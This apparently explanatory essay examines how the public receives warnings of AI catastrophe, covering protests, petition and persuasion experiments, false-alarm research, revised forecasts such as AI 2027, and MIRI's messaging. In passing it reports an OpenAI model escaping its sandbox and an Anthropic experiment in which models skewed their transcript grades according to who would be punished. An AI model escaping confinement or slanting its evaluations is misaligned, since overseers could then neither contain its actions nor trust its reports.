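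A lack of movement identity could explain part of this gap. Few people think of themselves as members of a movement against AI catastrophe, and van Zomeren and colleagues found that identifying with a movement correlated more strongly with action (0.43) than identifying with a disadvantaged group did (0.34). The October walkout drew on identities that people already had. Its partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. A nurse might join because the union is going, regardless of their views on extinction. That makes the crowd larger, but it also makes its size a weaker measure of how many people fear a catastrophe.

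### Does confrontation put people off?

A few protesters have gone further than marching. In August 2026, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police ended the protest (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The same month, Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn of San Francisco was to serve 14 days in jail. But most people who worry about AI catastrophe avoid such tactics. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes that their warnings are much more urgent than the measures they are willing to consider.

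Their caution has some support. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people read about more and less extreme protests. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, mainly because they identified with it less. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of its cause. This held largely regardless of their politics. If people protest because they identify with a movement, such tactics would also make them less likely to join.

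But radicals can also help the moderates in their own movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more after reading that another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. By that logic, Stop AI's blockades could reduce support for Stop AI and increase it for PauseAI, as long as the public can tell the two apart. Many people probably can't, because the movements are so small and new.

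A hunger strike may be an exception, since the experiments defined extreme protest as harmful to others or highly disruptive, and a hunger striker mainly harms himself.

Blame could also repel people whose help the campaigners need, such as the AI company employees who signed the petition to pace AI development. A campaign that calls their employers killers might make it harder for their colleagues to speak up, although nobody seems to have tested this.

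### A petition about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on political messages about AI and action. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a short statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. Participants then said whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org and whether politicians should intervene.

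The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and the balanced one combined the two. These are the differences from the control group, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
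| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", but the table shows this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement did better than those two, but had no clear effect on willingness to sign compared with saying nothing. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.

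A warning with someone to blame made people want action from politicians without making them more willing to act themselves. One reason may be that the politician in the statement promised to protect workers, which readers could have taken to mean that somebody was already dealing with the problem. The pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by nearly 7 points among people over 65, but Battiston and colleagues examined a dozen subgroups, so this result needs to be replicated.

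The experiment is weak evidence about anger itself. The pessimistic statement was mild, with only one phrase about tycoons, and it also raised fears about jobs. The experiment is even weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because none of the texts mentioned one, and people may respond differently to losing work than to losing their lives. The effects on policy views did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups.

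The experiment was somewhat reassuring about polarisation. The pessimistic statement increased concern about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic, and the effects didn't differ significantly between people on the left and right. Blaming tech companies for job losses was not yet a partisan message in late 2024.

About 43% of participants said they were willing to sign, but only 320 people, or about 3%, signed on the website, roughly one in 15 of those who had said yes. The survey's design probably widened the gap, because the link appeared only on the last screen, some time after people had made their choice. Signing also meant giving a name in an otherwise anonymous survey.

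Battiston and colleagues couldn't trace the real signatures to the statements people had read, so the table describes only stated willingness. But they could count the signatures for each petition, and the balanced one received 52%, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition with less anger and fear than either of the others. Perhaps people will privately endorse an angry text but prefer to put their name to a reasonable one.

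### Changing minds and getting signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that tested whether opinions are a good guide to action. If they are, a campaigner can use a questionnaire to choose the most persuasive message. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or animal welfare. Others talked with an AI about something neutral.

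The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also led people to give slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second.

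Those correlations are uncertain because each is based on very few data points. With 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and with eight versions the range is even wider.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, a chatbot that gave people facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. One that helped people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and one that could combine every strategy increased it by 23.7. Similarly, in the 1965 tetanus study, a specific plan got people to the clinic when a scarier message didn't. One of the eight strategies tried to stir people's emotions and also increased signing, but the differences between strategies were small.

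Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. A message can be good at persuading doubters but poor at getting supporters to act, or the reverse.

Anger may be better suited to moving believers to act than to persuading doubters. Readers who already believe that AI could kill everyone don't need more evidence, and the accusation that companies are taking this risk without consent might prompt them to write a letter. Doubters who read the same accusation may see only an activist with a grudge, and can become angry at the message instead of the companies (reactance). Neither experiment tested this. The petitions had nothing to do with AI catastrophe, and outside a paid survey few people would spend seven minutes with a chatbot designed to get their signature.

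### Voting against data centres

The clearest case of Americans acting against AI in large numbers is their opposition to data centres, which has little to do with extinction. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and mostly sided against the industry. Opponents often complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Research on collective action would predict this. Van Zomeren and colleagues distinguished between disadvantages that come from a particular event or decision and those built into society. One of their examples of the first kind is a plan to build a wind farm near people's homes, which is very similar to a plan to build a data centre there.

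| Type of disadvantage | Injustice | Efficacy | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an event or decision | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Built into society | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Anger and confidence predict action better when there is a specific decision to fight. A resident who opposes a data centre knows who wants to build it, what it might do to the electricity bill and how to stop it. Residents also already belong to a group, the town, and their votes count directly towards the result. A letter asking for a treaty, by contrast, can succeed only through a long series of decisions by other people.

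The votes don't prove that anger was the cause, since nobody seems to have measured it, and a resident can vote against a data centre calmly. Voting is also easier than protesting, especially for people who were going to the polls anyway. Towns where hardly anyone objected to data centres had less reason to hold a vote, so the results don't measure national opinion.

It is also unclear how much such votes reduce the risk of catastrophe. A company that loses in one town can build in another, and a rule about water use does not make an AI system safer. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow development a little. But many of these voters might drop their opposition if their electricity became cheaper.

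People who warn of catastrophe could still look for decisions with the same features. For example, they could say "Your senator votes on the testing bill on Thursday", which specifies a person, a choice and a date, instead of "humanity must change course".

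## Do dated predictions of doom cost the warners their credibility?

Missed dates probably reduce the credibility of people who warn about AI, but by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The clearest evidence comes from weather warnings. Some studies find that false alarms make people less likely to take precautions, and others find no difference. Stating a probability seems to limit the damage. Some of the AI "false alarms" that critics cite contained no prediction that could have failed by now.

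### False alarms that researchers can count

The cry-wolf hypothesis is that a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this in the laboratory and described the work in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told people to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them again. Their bodies showed weaker signs of fear after the second warning.

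People who feel less afraid in a laboratory might still take shelter from a real threat. Tornado warnings allow a more realistic test, because about three in four American ones have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the US with different false-alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

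Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that in the southeastern US, a county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and had little idea how their own county compared with others. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. An earlier survey did find a link between a county's actual ratio and how people responded. It also found that people disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

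Counties differ in many ways besides their false alarms, so an experiment is a better test of cause and effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. People who got more false alarms followed the advice less, but the effect was moderate, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people follow the advice more and make better decisions.

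Other laboratory experiments suggest that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check whether an alarm is real. Hardly anyone can check a claim about what AI will do in five years, so readers may rely more on the warner's record. A forecaster who has issued several false alarms regains some trust when a tornado arrives, but someone who warns of human extinction can point only to smaller incidents, such as the escape of an OpenAI model from its sandbox.

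### Why a good warning usually looks wrong

Suppose salting the roads costs a town $1,000, and leaving them untreated on an icy night costs $20,000. The town should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 5%. If the forecaster warns the town every time the chance is 10%, no ice will form after nine in ten of the warnings, even though every warning was good advice.

The same is true of someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen one time in ten. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave 10% warnings about ten unrelated dangers would have a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing none of them happen.

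If a warner gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date and none occurs, a reader's trust should fall, but it may not fall far. If a reader first thought it equally likely that the warner had the odds right and that the danger didn't exist, the first possibility now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the second still has 0.5. The reader's trust in the warner's odds should fall from 50% to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47%.

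| Chance the warner gave | Reader's trust before | Reader's trust after nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

A single miss should barely hurt the credibility of a warner who gave a 10% chance of disaster, but it should ruin that of one who gave 90%. Repeated misses add up, however. After ten unrelated 10% warnings with no disaster, trust that started at 50% should fall to about 26%, so the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" had good reason to doubt the boy.

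Forecasts of extinction are at a disadvantage because nobody would be left to see one come true. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck made this point about climate change in 2021. They collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had passed. They argued that such failures undermine trust in the science, but counting expired predictions doesn't measure trust.

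Warnings can also look wrong because they worked. Programmers spent years fixing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the fuss had been unnecessary. If a treaty prevented an AI catastrophe, its supporters could expect the same reaction.

### Four kinds of prediction about AI

Whether a statement about AI can turn out to be false, and when, depends on its type. The examples below are invented.

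| Kind of statement | Example | When could it be shown false? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast of capability | "AI will do all of a company's programming by the end of 2027" | At the end of 2027 |
| Dated forecast of catastrophe | "AI will kill everyone by 2030" | In 2030, if anyone is alive |
| Undated conditional warning | "If a company builds superhuman AI, it will escape control" | Only after a company builds it |
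| Probability | "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" | Never by one outcome, only by checking many of the same person's forecasts |

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional warning with no date, so a year without catastrophe can't refute it. That protects Yudkowsky and Soares from missed dates, but readers may reasonably distrust a claim they can't test until it's too late.

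Critics often treat all four kinds as dated forecasts of catastrophe. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, October 2026) attacked Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, for putting the chance of AI killing everyone in roughly the next ten years at 10%. Jones compared this with failed predictions from the technology industry, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. But Hubinger's ten years had barely begun, and if AI has not killed everyone by 2036, that will be the outcome Hubinger considered 90% likely.

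Jones was writing for Pull the Plug, a campaign against AI, so the accusation doesn't come only from AI's supporters. The complaint that people at AI companies give round numbers without evidence is fairer than the comparison with Gates. The 10% figure is hard to refute, but that doesn't help the warners' credibility if nobody can say where the figure comes from.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a longer series of predicted disasters, including nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. A poor record of such predictions is a reason to start out sceptical of a new one. But these dangers have little in common, and different people warned of them, so the fact that none has ended civilisation is weak evidence about whether anyone can control AI.

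### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive content as possible misuses, and doesn't mention extinction. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Many people remember OpenAI calling a harmless chatbot too dangerous for the world, which is a much stronger warning than the one it gave.

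The press coverage was less careful. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article urging the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to study each one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outside researchers replicated all or part of the work during the year.

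When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners had found that people rated the model's text as fairly credible (6.91 out of 10) and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. People have since used more capable models for spam and fake news, which suggests OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but too cautious about this model.

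The other standard example is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but gave no date or probability for such a loss. The laboratories didn't pause, and civilisation has survived their training of much more powerful systems.

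The signatories had recommended a precaution, which can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. But they had also asked for the pause to start immediately, and a reader could easily take that to mean that GPT-4's successor would be catastrophic. When campaigners make urgent demands, people may hold them to a date they never gave. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, did give a range in 2023, expecting AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. That forecast can't fail until 2043, yet critics have already accused him of crying wolf.

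### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent AI warning with a year in its title. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and build superhuman AI during 2027. In one of its two endings, people slow down and keep control, and in the other, AI wipes out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the group behind it, the AI Futures Project.

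2027 was the group's mode (the single most likely year), not its median (the date by which they thought the chance was 50%). Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% later. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. This forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027, which few people would guess from a scenario named after that year.

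AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts for when AGI will arrive that Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, have given over the years. Some of the early ones are approximate.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
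| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast back by about two and a half years after *AI 2027* came out. The Independent quoted his explanation that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Guardian and others presented this as an expert delaying doomsday, and the Irish Examiner began *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* by saying he had "rolled back" the timeline.

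The forecasters replied that they had never been confident about 2027. They also complained that several articles had compared their old mode with a new model's output and attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. These mistakes made the revision look much larger than it was. But the forecasters admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently, and they added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario.

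Unlike most forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on one programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They had also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading AI company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They did the grading themselves, but published the predictions and results so that others could check them.

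The predicted dates moved closer again during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Yet in October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported the January revision and got both years wrong, describing it as a change in Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2034. Evidently, a story about a failed prediction can persist long after it has been corrected.

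In one experiment in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022), changes in a weather forecast from one day to the next reduced people's trust in it, but inaccuracy reduced trust more. If that applies to AI, people who warn of AI catastrophe are better off revising their dates than defending old ones.

There is little sign that the January headlines calmed the public, since Pew found Americans about as concerned about AI in June 2026 as in 2023. But many Americans had probably never heard of *AI 2027*, so the finding is weak evidence of how its readers reacted.

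### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also expected AI to improve too slowly. In 2022, Lifland admitted having "badly underestimated" AI's progress in competition mathematics and on a broad test of academic knowledge, as had the crowd of other forecasters. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI moved 29 years earlier, a far bigger revision than the one that made the news.

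Scepticism was popular in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* described it as only slightly better than earlier models at some tasks and worse at others. The critic Gary Marcus wrote that AGI timelines of two to three years didn't "even pass the sniff test". According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, it was a "weird time to be an AI doomer", though the researchers interviewed, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were still worried.

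By November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months sooner than in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large.

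All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Newspapers treated that year as a failed prediction in January, but by November it was the group's forecast again. The forecast may still prove wrong, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

Marcus complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that short timelines helped AI companies by advertising their products, and may lead to "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. That worry is reasonable whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2040. But he also repeats his statement from 2025 that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists only at menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". That statement is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate.

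A predicted date that is too late can do more harm than one that is too early. If governments prepare for 2035 and superhuman AI arrives in 2027, they lose eight years in which they could have negotiated a treaty. Governments that prepare eight years too early have spent money sooner than they needed to and may be slower to believe the next warning.

### Warning without a date

A warning that AI could kill everyone "one day" has no date that can pass and prove it wrong, but it may also remove the reason to act now. Some people rejected the 2023 extinction statement because they thought AI wasn't a threat yet, and in the climate megastudy, making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most.

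Putting a date on a prediction doesn't guarantee attention either. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their biggest predictive error was about public interest in AI. Their chosen survey measure showed no increase, although they thought AI had become more prominent in other ways.

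A very near date can also make readers doubt that the remedy will work. In the EPPM's terms, it raises perceived susceptibility but may lower perceived response efficacy. Governments took about eight years to agree on the 1963 test ban treaty, so readers who expect superhuman AI next year may think there is no time for a treaty. If they expect it in ten years, they may think there is no hurry.

It therefore seems better to give a range and a probability, and to base the urgency on how long the remedy takes. Both warnings from the first section mention a catastrophe that "could happen within ten years", which can't be shown false but doesn't tell readers how likely it is either. A campaigner could write this instead:

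> Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Others think that is ten years or more away, and nobody knows who is right. A treaty could take years to negotiate, so governments need to start now.

If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, this text will still be true. The road-salting experiment suggests that stating the uncertainty need not make people less willing to follow advice, though its participants had many nights to learn how far to trust the forecast. The text may also frighten people less than a flat prediction would. But in the Oxford experiment, readers found the fearful article less credible than the others even though it had no failed prediction behind it, so a campaigner may not have much credibility to spare.

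## How has the public received calls to halt AI or face extinction?

Calls to halt AI have reached millions of people and won some prominent supporters, but most American voters prefer safety rules to a ban when pollsters offer both. It is unclear whether the calls have made milder measures more acceptable.

The strongest form of the message is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), so governments must stop everyone from building it. This resembles the treaty warning from the first section, but it treats catastrophe as nearly certain rather than possible and calls for a much more drastic treaty. Readers can doubt the danger, the remedy or both.

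### The *Time* essay

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he hadn't signed that March's pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that people would get no second attempt because the first failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the biggest computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

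The essay got attention quickly. A journalist asked about it at a White House briefing, and Business Insider contrasted it with the milder letter, which had 1,125 signatures at the time.

Much of the argument was about the airstrikes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers discussed long extracts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Defenders said that any serious treaty ultimately relies on force, and that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a wider war. A critic replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. Another critic, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane".

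Their disagreement is partly about probability. If enforcing a halt would prevent an AI catastrophe but add a 10% risk of nuclear war, someone who thinks AI is 99% likely to kill everyone should accept that risk. Someone who puts the likelihood at 5% would be swapping a smaller risk for a larger one, although some people would survive a nuclear war. The essay's remedy therefore makes sense only to readers who already accept most of its claim about the danger.

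One forum member sent the essay to four friends who didn't work on AI. The first struggled to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour slowing down drastically. The second wanted safeguards but thought the essay was overwrought and skipped steps in its argument. These are only anecdotes, but both friends supported something milder than Yudkowsky asked for.

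### Why MIRI won't soften the message

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on technical research into making AI safe. It concluded that this work was going far too slowly, and in 2023 it began moving into communications and policy. Yudkowsky had earlier argued against relying on policy. When a reader brought this up, he said he still wasn't very optimistic: "There is just nothing else left."

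In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set itself the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It gave three reasons for ignoring advice to be more diplomatic:

- Many other organisations already give a watered-down version in public, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI.
- Audiences are tired of political messaging and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
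- Only the full message will motivate governments to do something so drastic.

MIRI expected legislators to weaken any bill through compromise unless they understood that their own children would die. It accepted that, in the short term, some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings.

The third reason matters most, and MIRI offered no evidence for it. The experiments on fear appeals don't support it either, since going from moderate to high fear added nothing on average. But those experiments tested ordinary readers, and MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their advisers. MIRI also believes the message, which is a reason no experiment could refute. Calling AI merely risky would mislead people about what MIRI thinks.

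A reader of the *Time* essay asked whether a weaker measure that governments will adopt is better than a stronger one they won't. Weak rules are well worth having if each one removes part of the risk, but if superintelligence kills everyone whenever somebody builds it, they help only by buying time. MIRI made one smaller request, that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the laws and controls needed to stop development later.

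### The book

In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that every person on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. They also offer hope, arguing that people can still prevent this, but only if governments act.

They want an international halt. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then set out a fuller version, which would let people keep using today's AI.

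The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI (2025) reports that interviews with its authors drew millions of views. Its endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and included a retired three-star general. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect and was looking for someone to measure which arguments worked.

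The attention didn't bring in as much money as MIRI had hoped. Its fundraiser that winter aimed for $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, but donors gave just over $1.8 million. MIRI later received some large gifts, which it described in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Reviewers disagreed about the remedy as well as the danger:

| Reviewer | View of the danger | View of the remedy |
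|---|---|---|
| David Shariatmadari, *The Guardian* | Serious | People can still avert disaster |
| Tom Whipple, *The Times* | Credible | Could see no way out |
| Steven Levy, *Wired* | Probably too bizarre to be true | Even less likely than the catastrophe |

Whipple's reaction should worry MIRI most. In the EPPM's terms, he perceived a high threat and almost no response efficacy, the combination that leads to fear control. Levy doubted both the threat and the treaty's efficacy, so a better case for the treaty might not have moved him.

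Harsher reviewers attacked the argument itself. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in *The New York Times*, and Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that it failed to make a scientific case. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, gives a more detailed objection in *More Was Possible*. According to the book, humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling such a system. Collier argues that this assumes AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. If progress is more gradual, researchers can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't need a sudden leap.

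Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the thesis unproven. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against it. They have a stake in the question because, as they acknowledge, critics say their work will destroy the world.

Some readers defended the bluntness. In *The title is reasonable*, a writer less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares still thinks the book's title is probably true. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets tone aside and addresses only whether the book is right.

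A softer title might have satisfied people who found the book overconfident, but not those who thought the reasoning was bad. New evidence may do more to persuade the second group. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, had criticised the book for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later reposted it with a note about an Anthropic experiment in which AI models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get a transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer took this as a sign that AI systems might be starting to want things.

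Other critics think the message does harm even if parts of it are true. Some people who hear that only a decades-long global ban will work may conclude that nothing will. Others may decide that all AI safety work is a campaign to stop AI. One advocate of safety research described a wealthy potential donor who took the risk seriously but wouldn't consider funding any work on it, because the donor thought the whole field was seeking a ban that would never happen. The advocate guessed that the *Time* essay was largely responsible.

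### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made much the same demand in milder terms. Its one-sentence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

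The statement is easier to support than the book because it doesn't propose airstrikes or limits on chips, or claim that everyone will die. People who worry mainly about jobs or the power of tech companies can sign it too. But it leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and how scientists could reach a consensus on the safety of something nobody has built, so its signatories might disagree once a government drafted the law.

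### A Harvard audience

The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is the best measurement so far of how an audience responds to the book's argument. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

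Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
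| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

The newcomers' shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, all nine would go up only one time in 512. The experts' shift could easily be due to chance, because only two of them moved, and both would go down one time in four. Experts may have moved less because they had heard the arguments before.

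These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares began, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who find the idea ridiculous probably didn't attend, so the survey doesn't measure how they would react. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the talk. If the least impressed were the most likely to skip the second survey, the results overstate the talk's effect.

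The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour. Attendees could also guess what answer the speaker hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper, decided how to analyse the answers, and both had an interest in the event's success.

The organisers of a future event could solve much of this by accepting more ticket requests than there are seats and drawing lots. A week later, they could survey the winners and losers without mentioning the talk. Both groups would have wanted to attend, so any difference between them would show what effect attending still had a week later.

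### How wording changes support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of the June poll described earlier, in which the ban on more powerful AI would last only "for the time being". The first three rows of the table come from this poll. The other rows come from two groups that favour prohibiting superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025, and the British campaign group ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll in the UK that year.

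| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Should companies have to show they can control AI smarter than humans before they build it? | 82% yes |
| When should anyone develop superhuman AI? (Future of Life Institute) | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
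| Should the UK outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans? (ControlAI) | 60% yes |

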